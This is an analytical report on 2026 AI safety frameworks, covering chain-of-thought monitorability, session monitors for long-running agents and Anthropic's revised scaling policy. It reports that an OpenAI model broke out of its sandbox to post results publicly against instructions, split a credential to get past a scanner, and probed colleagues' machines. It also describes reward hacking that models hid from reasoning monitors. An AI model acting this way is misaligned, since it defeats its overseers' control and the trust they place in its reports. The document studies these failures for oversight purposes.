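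One technical reason to expect an informative record is that standard models cannot reason through long sequences without a chain of thought, as the Frontier Model Forum noted in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). If a model could manage only three steps silently, but copying itself outside the company took thirty, it would have to write down much of its plan.

The other reason is that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning if developers reward its results and never grade that reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly so that nobody would later feel pressure to make it look presentable.

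Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turned the idea into a safety case in which the developer shows that the model has no dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and that monitors can detect any dangerous ability that the chain of thought makes possible. The first claim is a narrower inability argument, so it has the same weakness. A model that gets better at reasoning without a chain of thought uses up the margin, as Model B did.

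Early results supported chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that monitors did far better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum credited this kind of monitoring with revealing cases of scheming and of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The Forum also said the method works best against harms that need complex reasoning.

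### What would defeat the premise

The premise fails if a model can do dangerous work without writing it down, if it can keep its intentions out of what it writes, or if the monitor misses the evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the premise into a sequence of five conditions, all of which must hold, and proposes an indicator for each. When several indicators give a warning, the earliest failed condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed.

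In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect whether this premise holds. They used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

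Models did more without visible reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity (was better at predicting text). Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could improve a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues called the measures of both abilities imperfect, but concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

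The result on perplexity is the most worrying, because better prediction is the purpose of pretraining. A company can stop grading its models' reasoning more easily than it can give up better base models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence of the same link and asked every leading company to publish its own figures.

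In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their chains of thought, and that this ability declined with more post-training. By November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning could increase it. The two studies may have covered different models and training, but a developer that had based a safety case on the March result would have had to reopen it.

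Google measured what happens when developers grade a model's reasoning, according to the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small experimental training run with such grading, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was not graded, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

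If the total number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, a monitor that relied on such mentions would have found about 10 percent fewer hacks. Staff would have thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

A company can apply this pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that were harder to measure. Pachocki also notes that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

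By September 2026, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had the same problem. OpenAI reported in the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), Pachocki had helped write the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report such changes. The European Union's code of practice now calls for developers to file these reports with the EU's AI Office. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

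Inability arguments also weaken when testers can no longer trust a model's chain of thought. That reasoning might once have revealed that a model did badly on a hacking test on purpose. Without that check, testers have less assurance that a low score reflects low ability. Researchers at the institute had already looked beyond monitoring in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), for which they interviewed experts about how AI systems may also become harder to audit and investigate.

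### More layers or a new argument

Developers have mostly responded by treating visible reasoning as one protection among several. Korbak and colleagues had recommended using it alongside other methods, and the Frontier Model Forum called it a layer of defence, not a "silver bullet". In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described layered protections, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. Pachocki hopes to add monitors that examine a model's internal activity as well as its text.

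Layers of protection are useful because a harmful action has to get past all of them, but a safety case that lists several layers may still depend mainly on one. Suppose one monitor reads a model's reasoning and misses 5 percent of harmful actions, while another sees only the actions and misses 40 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 2 percent of harmful actions get past both. If the model's reasoning then becomes so uninformative that the first monitor misses 60 percent, that share rises to 24 percent, even though the second monitor works as well as before.

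*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. It says OpenAI uses no other technique that looks inside the model, although the company is investing in several. It predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its current job.

Schulz's two claims help show when more layers are enough. If a model still needs its chain of thought for dangerous work but monitors miss some of the evidence, the company can patch the safeguard with better monitors or tighter limits on what the model can do. If the model can do the dangerous work without a chain of thought, the company no longer has a reason to expect evidence in the text and needs a different argument, for example that isolation would contain the model whatever it tried to do. Isolation may already be one of the layers, but the company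 would now have to show that it works without the reasoning monitor.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers consider the risks of a new architecture before building it. Their example is a design that performs better but makes the chain of thought harder to understand. The proposal is relevant to Astra, which, according to a report cited by draganover, is a "looped transformer", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing anything. If a model no longer needs to write down some of its reasoning, a company cannot restore that reasoning by adding a monitor after training.

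Pachocki accepts much of the criticism but still favours more layers. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress, and believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He also favours slowing down, so that developers need not rely on a weakened argument while they look for a better one.

Google DeepMind may face the same choice. Version 3.1 of its framework gives chain-of-thought monitoring as its example of an extra safeguard for risky internal use. But Cheng reports that Gemini models generally control their reasoning better than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this when Google released it, because the test for it did not exist yet. If that control makes monitoring unreliable, the company will have to find another safeguard or show that its model lacks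 harmful tendencies. The framework offers only general factors for judging whether it has succeeded.

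## Long context and long-running agents

Even a monitor that reads all of a model's reasoning can miss harm if it judges each step separately. This problem grew as models gained two linked abilities, accepting much longer inputs and working on one task for hours or days.

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier work. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent adds to its context whenever it runs a command or reads a file, so a larger context lets it keep track of a longer task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* cites better understanding of long inputs as one reason the new model was more effective at powering agents.

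### Why judging each step is not enough

Many safeguards for AI assistants check one message or one action at a time. For example, a filter blocks a forbidden request, or the software asks the user to approve a sensitive command. This works when each harmful act is recognisable by itself, but it can miss a dangerous project that a person spreads over many innocent-looking questions, or a series of permitted actions by an agent that together produce a result nobody would have approved.

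A long session also gives an agent more attempts, so persistence alone can make it more dangerous. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of escaping the sandbox (the closed environment the agent works in), the chance of escape is about 3 percent after three attempts and about 95 percent after 300. The real odds may be worse, because an agent can learn from each blocked attempt what the safeguard detects. A test that stops after a few minutes would usually not reveal this risk.

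In 2024, researchers found that very long prompts could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so tests that use only short prompts may overstate how well those refusals work.

### The release of GPT-4.1 without a system card

OpenAI's GPT-4o models could process 128,000 tokens. GPT-4.1, which came out on 14 April 2025 according to the University of Florida's *GPT-4.1* page, could process a million. OpenAI presented the increase as useful for programming, legal work and customer support, and its launch post had no section on safety.

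The model could find a single hidden detail anywhere in a million tokens of text. But when it had to trace connections through a large network described in the text, its score fell from 61.7 percent on inputs under 128,000 tokens to 19 percent on longer ones. OpenAI could have used such results to argue that the extra length added little dangerous ability, but it published no such argument.

OpenAI also published no system card for GPT-4.1. In February it had published the *GPT-4.5 system card* for the model that GPT-4.1 was to replace for software developers. The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and the *o3 and o4-mini system card* was the first under that version.

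CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the missing report, pointed to two texts. The first was the scope rule in version 2, which covers a release only if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report. The second was a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritise testing for models more powerful overall than the industry's best.

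This defence is partly convincing. GPT-4.1 scored 48.1 percent on a hard mathematics test, against 74.3 percent for o1 and 87.3 percent for o3-mini, and OpenAI had rated neither of those models above medium risk. But GPT-4.1 beat both of them on a test of fixing real software, where it scored 54.6 percent, and that result matters more for an agent.

The scope rule is also a weaker defence than it seems, because OpenAI released the model before publishing the rule. The rule also covers existing models that gain "significant new features" if these mean the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. An almost eightfold increase in context could be such a feature, and OpenAI needed to explain why it was not. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, thought it was better for OpenAI to drop a commitment to test fine-tuned models than to keep it and ignore it, but he wanted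 the company to be clearer that it had dropped it.

SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser with security instructions written for GPT-4o, and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours on new instructions. The findings show that a model can need fresh safety testing even if it is not the most capable one available. The test provides little evidence about long context, since the instructions were under 1,400 words.

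Neither version 2 nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists context length as a risk. That is defensible, because long context could make any of the tracked risks worse but is not a separate kind of harm, so it belongs in the rules for testing. Version 2 calls for tests with the "highest-capability tier of system settings", which might include the longest inputs, but testers have to work that out themselves.

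### What OpenAI's long-running model did

The clearest evidence about long sessions comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It concerns an unreleased model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. The company gave some staff monitored access, then paused that access because the model kept trying to get round its restrictions.

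In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better training method. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions told entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results.

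OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak was harmless in this case, but it could not be undone, and a monitor that raised the alarm only after the session would have been too late.

In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential by splitting it into pieces, so that the scanner never received it whole. The model told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

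OpenAI's existing tests missed this behaviour partly because the company had built them for models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, so there was less to find. Staff also cannot reproduce every condition of real work in a test. Sheahan (2026), an OpenAI researcher, had written six months earlier in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only once people use a model.

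### How OpenAI changed its safeguards

OpenAI made three main changes before restoring access. First, it turned the incidents into tests designed to provoke the same kinds of failure. OpenAI reports that when a model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use.

OpenAI's second change was to train the model to retain instructions during long runs, because it had found that its models became worse at remembering them. OpenAI says the model then stayed aligned for longer.

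The third was a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

OpenAI had looked at whole sessions before. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described a monitor, in use by March, that read an agent's actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. But OpenAI lacked a safeguard that could both assess a sequence of actions and stop it in time.

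| | Controls on single actions | Monitor reported in March 2026 | Monitor reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | One action | The completed session | The session so far |
| When | Before the action | After the session ends | While the agent is working |
| What it can do | Block the action or ask for approval | Send the case to a person | Pause the session and alert the user |

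The new monitor's task is harder than a filter's. If the monitor reread the entire session after every step, it would read 500,500 steps in total over a 1,000-step session (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000). Using summaries or checking less often reduces the work, but the monitor may then lose the detail that connects two distant actions. It also needs to understand long context. GPT-4.1's poor score at tracing connections through long inputs shows how a model could read a whole record and still miss the pattern, though newer models may do better.

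### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says they caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that it judged every action they missed to be low-severity. It had seen no serious circumvention since restoring limited access several weeks earlier.

OpenAI gives almost no figures apart from the hour the model took to escape. It does not report how many situations it replayed, what share of bad actions the monitor caught or how often the monitor raised false alarms. The replays were also imperfect copies, and the model did not always attempt the same action again. Their biggest limitation is that they covered known failures, when the original problem was that tests had missed failures no one had anticipated.

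The label "low severity" also understates some of the misses. In one, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried to reach those of other employees without good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm only because it happened to time out before it ran.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing a candid account, but argued that it had not dealt with the cause of the model's attempts to break out. He said the new safeguards mostly catch these attempts and do less to remove the model's reason for making them. He warned that more capable models will find ways around the patches if OpenAI uses each incident only to "patch the marginal issue over and over".

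The credential incident supports this criticism. Better memory for instructions might have kept the model from posting to GitHub, where it had two conflicting instructions. It would not have kept the model from evading the scanner, because the model wrote that it was doing so deliberately. OpenAI gave memory only as an example of its alignment work, so it may have done more, but it does not report how often the retrained model still attempts such actions. Without that figure, the case for restoring access depends mainly on the monitor.

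The monitor depends on how the user responds to its alerts, and an employee who wants a long job finished has a reason to dismiss them. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework suggests supporting this kind of safeguard with studies showing that users reliably understand a monitor's alerts and act on them before significant harm occurs. OpenAI's account includes no such study.

### Whether the frameworks recorded the change

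Moving real-time oversight from individual actions to the whole session redesigns the safeguard. The old controls were based on the assumption that if every action was acceptable, the result would be too. Once that assumption failed, a safety case based on it had to claim instead that the monitor can detect a harmful sequence early enough to stop it, and it needed new evidence about detection rates and response times. In aviation, a change counts as significant if an assumption used for certification no longer holds.

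The redesign could still be a patch to the Preparedness Framework because it didn't change the framework's scope or logic. Version 2 already covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. Its list of possible safeguards includes an AI monitor that supervises "agent actions", human approval of those actions, and later review of the logs. The list is only illustrative, so OpenAI could add a session monitor without amending the framework. Long-range autonomy remained a research category. thezvi had opposed that decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* in 2025 because autonomy was advancing so quickly.

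The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes a little closer to addressing long-running agents. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a model that can work autonomously for "extended, sustained periods of time" and can evade human control in ways that monitors cannot reliably detect. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and the document does not mention monitoring whole sessions.

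ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, reports in *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that one sentence changed on that framework's web page the day after OpenAI published its July account. A link to the account replaced a link to a post about teenagers' access to AI. This was probably an update to a list of recent posts and not a policy decision. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded only formatting and editorial changes for September.

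OpenAI acknowledged that its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, needed updating. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company described monitoring the full sequence of activity in research runs as well, and promised to revise the framework to bring its safeguards together. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

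One argument for leaving such details out of a framework is that a rule requiring approval of each action would have been obsolete by 2026. But the omission also means that OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to keeping the session monitor or to meeting any minimum standard with it. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less often, without weakening it. It has not published a detection rate that would let outsiders check this.

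## Anthropic replaces its if-then policy in 2026

Anthropic began 2026 with a safety framework containing a promise it thought it might be unable to keep. OpenAI had avoided making such a promise about its new session monitor by leaving the monitor out of its framework. On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0. This is the clearest rebuild among these cases because the company announced it as a rewrite.

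Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) opened with a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still describes the protections that dangerous models ought to have, but as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

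### The old logic and the new

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | To carry out the company's own plans, whatever its rivals do |
| Standard for safeguards | The safety level that matches the model's abilities | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to all developers |
| Risk that matters | The risk from Anthropic's models | The risk from all developers' models together |
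| If safeguards fall short | Pause until they are ready | Report the gap, and delay only in certain situations |
| Work on future safeguards | Requirements attached to each level | Public goals that the company grades |

Version 3.0 sets out four capability thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each threshold, it gives Anthropic's own plan and a recommendation for the industry. The gap between the plan and the recommendation is wider for more dangerous capabilities. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards and expects to meet its own recommendation continuously, though it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

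For automated research, the recommendation is far more demanding. A developer should show that malicious insiders, and even users backed by leading states, could not get significant help towards a catastrophe. The controls on insiders should bind everyone up to the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to research unconventional security methods, keep central logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, improve its own attacks on the safeguards and publish the results. The company could complete all of this work without meeting any part of its recommendation to developers.

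Version 3.0 also stops defining safety levels for future models, because Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make, which brings the policy closer to a safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that developers will disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment is adequate.

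### A Roadmap of goals that do not bind

Anthropic now sets out its plans for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, protection against misuse, and public policy. The goals are supposed to be ambitious but achievable. They are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic may change them, but it says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it missed it. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full Roadmap, and the public sees a redacted version.

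One completed goal shows how the grading works. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 and had only "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, staff built an automated attack system, compared its findings with those from bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

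That goal was useful because it set a checkable comparison and a deadline, which the company beat by almost three months. Other goals were less demanding. On 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two goals, including launching its "moonshot" security projects. Launching a project does not make a model harder to steal, though the company did replace that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Anthropic both sets and grades all of these goals.

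### How Risk Reports work

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.0, each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. It automatically includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

For each threat, staff describe what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. They must then explain why the benefits justify that risk. Each report must also record where the company departed from the practices in its previous report and which Roadmap goals it missed. This is more informative than a list of which thresholds a model has crossed, because readers can see how the company gets from its evidence to its decision.

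Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how close these documents have come to safety cases. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, which together use all three kinds of argument that Goemans and colleagues distinguish. The first claim, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are about trustworthiness, including a claim that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. The rest are about control, meaning whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

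Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment. Its argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, which the report supports partly with experience of earlier models. The report also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and experience of earlier models cannot rule out such a change.

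Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, defined by the AI research threshold, and its public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. None of Anthropic's models counted as highly capable in February 2026, although the company was already running trial reviews. Reviewers receive an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can criticise a decision to continue but cannot stop it. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff.

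### Three reasons for the rewrite

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were "essentially chat interfaces". The company hoped that the policy would force it to build safeguards and that competitors would copy it. It also hoped that capability thresholds would create agreement about the dangers, and that governments would help with the hardest protections by the time models needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true and the other two had not. It gave three reasons for changing the policy:

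- **Ambiguous thresholds.** The company could not tell whether some models had crossed a threshold, and its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act.
- **Slow government action.** Politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Requirements that one company may be unable to meet.** Anthropic's example is SL5, the highest security level defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations in the world. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from the national security community.

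The first reason for the rewrite was that as models became more capable, it became harder to tell whether they had crossed the policy's thresholds. Biology tests had become inconclusive by May 2025. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said this was increasingly hard to establish with confidence.

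The second reason is unrelated to model capabilities. The third is partly related, since stronger models bring the higher requirements closer to taking effect, but those requirements are hard to meet because of the state of computer security and the lack of government help.

The capability reason explains the main change least well. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model with uncertain test results as though it had crossed the threshold. That rule worked for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic says the resulting safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Ambiguous results were a good reason to improve the tests or replace the thresholds with simpler ones, but not to stop promising safeguards.

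Anthropic justifies that step in the policy's introduction by describing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The premise that failed was therefore mainly political. The old policy could ask for very strong safeguards at the upper levels because Anthropic expected governments and other companies to be helping by then.

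The SL5 example is also weaker than it appears. The strictest security that version 3.0 recommends is "roughly in line with RAND SL4", one level below SL5. If SL4 would be enough for a whole industry that could automate its own research, the impossibility of SL5 does not show that Anthropic had to abandon its promise. One company may be unable to reach SL4 either, but Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite includes no estimate of whether it could.

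### Appendix A and the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, which Appendix A defines by what the company's competitors are doing. Both involve highly capable models, which in February meant models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
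| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the omission is deliberate. The company can go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger others already create. It must then publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

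Under version 2.2, doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards, but Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it can continue when it is unsure about them. Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

OpenAI's clause on competitors has the opposite default. A company that knew nothing about its rivals would have to keep its normal safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but would have no duty to delay under Anthropic's. This comparison makes OpenAI's clause look somewhat stricter than it is, because OpenAI normally requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

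The appendix stopped being hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The first duty to delay requires clear evidence of a lead, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, so that duty probably did not apply. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold is careful, which would be difficult to obtain.

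### The first test: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, within weeks of adopting the new policy, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not make it available to the general public.

The policy did not require this restriction. None of its four thresholds covers hacking by users, either in version 3.0 or in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. The sabotage threshold is the closest, because a model that can break into computers could do more damage if it acted against its developer. But that threshold covers harm by a misaligned model, and Anthropic plans to address it by describing the risk in its reports.

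Appendix A did not require the restriction either. Its duties to delay depended on a highly capable model, and Anthropic first declared in November that the relevant threshold had been met. The reporting duties, which covered internal models that posed greater risks, had the same gap because a footnote limited those risks to ones arising from the four thresholds.

The policy did allow the restriction. Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remains free not to train or deploy a model in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. The company therefore made the decision on its own judgement, without its rules requiring it.

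Limiting the release of Mythos Preview was cautious, and sensible if the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic believed. But no public standard specified how good at hacking a model had to be before Anthropic withheld it, what safeguards would justify a wider release, or who had to agree. The company could have released the model to everyone without breaking its policy.

OpenAI's framework worked better here. It already tracked cybersecurity, and the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex triggered a list of requirements, though OpenAI disputed one of them. Anthropic could have patched the gap in its own policy by adding a fifth threshold. It has amended the policy several times since April but has not added one.

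One possible explanation is the policy's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic may think that most cyberattacks fall short of that. But the company withheld Mythos Preview, a finished product, because of its hacking ability, so a framework for deciding when models are too dangerous to release ought to cover hacking.

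### Four amendments in 134 days

Anthropic took almost thirteen months to replace its first policy with version 2.0. After version 3.0, it published four amendments in less than five months.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold and confirms that the company may pause in other situations |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Trust new powers over external review |
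| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel weapons and revises the rules for analysing individual models between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold again and changes what Risk Reports cover and who sees them |

All four were patches. The most useful was version 3.2, because it made external review less dependent on Anthropic's judgement. Under version 3.0, the Trust could have a report treated as heavily redacted, but a review was compulsory only if the report also covered a highly capable model. The Trust can now request a public or private review of any Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the Trust, and the Trust receives regular briefings.

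A less visible change in version 3.1 loosened the internal review of Risk Reports. Version 3.0 had required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each report. The new text requires comprehensive internal feedback but no longer specifies that the reviewers must be separate. On its public page, Anthropic described the two main edits in version 3.1 as minor clarifications, but in the policy's changelog it wrote that the new wording of the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

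Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and try to give a brief reason for it. But only a group of at least 200 employees is guaranteed the complete report, which previously went to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that, as the company grew, some material was too sensitive to share so widely. It had counted on employees to object if a public version left out something important, so having fewer readers weakens that check slightly. Each report also now describes the company as it was on a set date, up to 30 days before publication.

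Anthropic had promised to keep revising the policy, and it corrected some unclear wording soon after readers pointed it out, so frequent amendments don't show that the rebuild failed. But three of the four amendments reworded a capability threshold, and Anthropic conceded in July that the AI research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Ambiguous thresholds were the company's first reason for the rewrite, yet version 3.0 still used thresholds to trigger external reviews and the company's duties to delay. The rebuild changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold, but left the problem of determining when a model has crossed one to later amendments.

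Anthropic then stopped amending the policy, even as its practice changed. By 2 December 2026, it had declared the AI research threshold met and was holding back new models, but it still listed version 3.4 as current.

### Honest redesign or retreat

Two facts support Anthropic's account of the rewrite as an honest redesign. First, Anthropic rejected the easier option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply, because that would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Second, it changed its promise in 2026 before any model had reached the undefined higher levels, and it explained the change in public. In May 2025, by contrast, it had narrowed a security requirement eight days before releasing the model that needed it.

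The change can be seen as a retreat from the old policy, which implied that Anthropic should not build a model if nobody could make it secure enough. The company instead treated that impossibility as a reason to change the policy. A promise to stop is most valuable when a company would lose the most by stopping, and Anthropic removed the promise for those situations by turning its strictest standards into recommendations.

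Anthropic replies that if it stopped on its own, the world would not be safer. That depends on how much good the company does by staying among the leading developers. Suppose, for illustration, that its next model would add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. A pause that ended the influence of its research, example and lobbying would do harm if that influence lowered the risk from everyone else by two points, but the pause would be better if the reduction were only half a point. Nobody has measured either number, and Anthropic is making the estimate even though it has a stake in avoiding a pause.

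There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, some companies added similar classifiers for biological weapons, and GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competitors become interested in a safety practice when job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. But most of this influence came from a policy that contained the old promise, and if other companies copy what Anthropic does, they can also copy version 3.0.

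The Roadmap may also motivate staff less than the if-then policy did. Anthropic's best evidence that its policy improved safety is that staff built better classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, which was a condition for releasing a model. If staff miss a Roadmap goal, the company has to admit it publicly but can still go ahead with the next release. The early completion of the jailbreak goal suggests that a public target can motivate people too, but the company wanted to reach that goal anyway. A goal that conflicts with a launch date will be a harder test.

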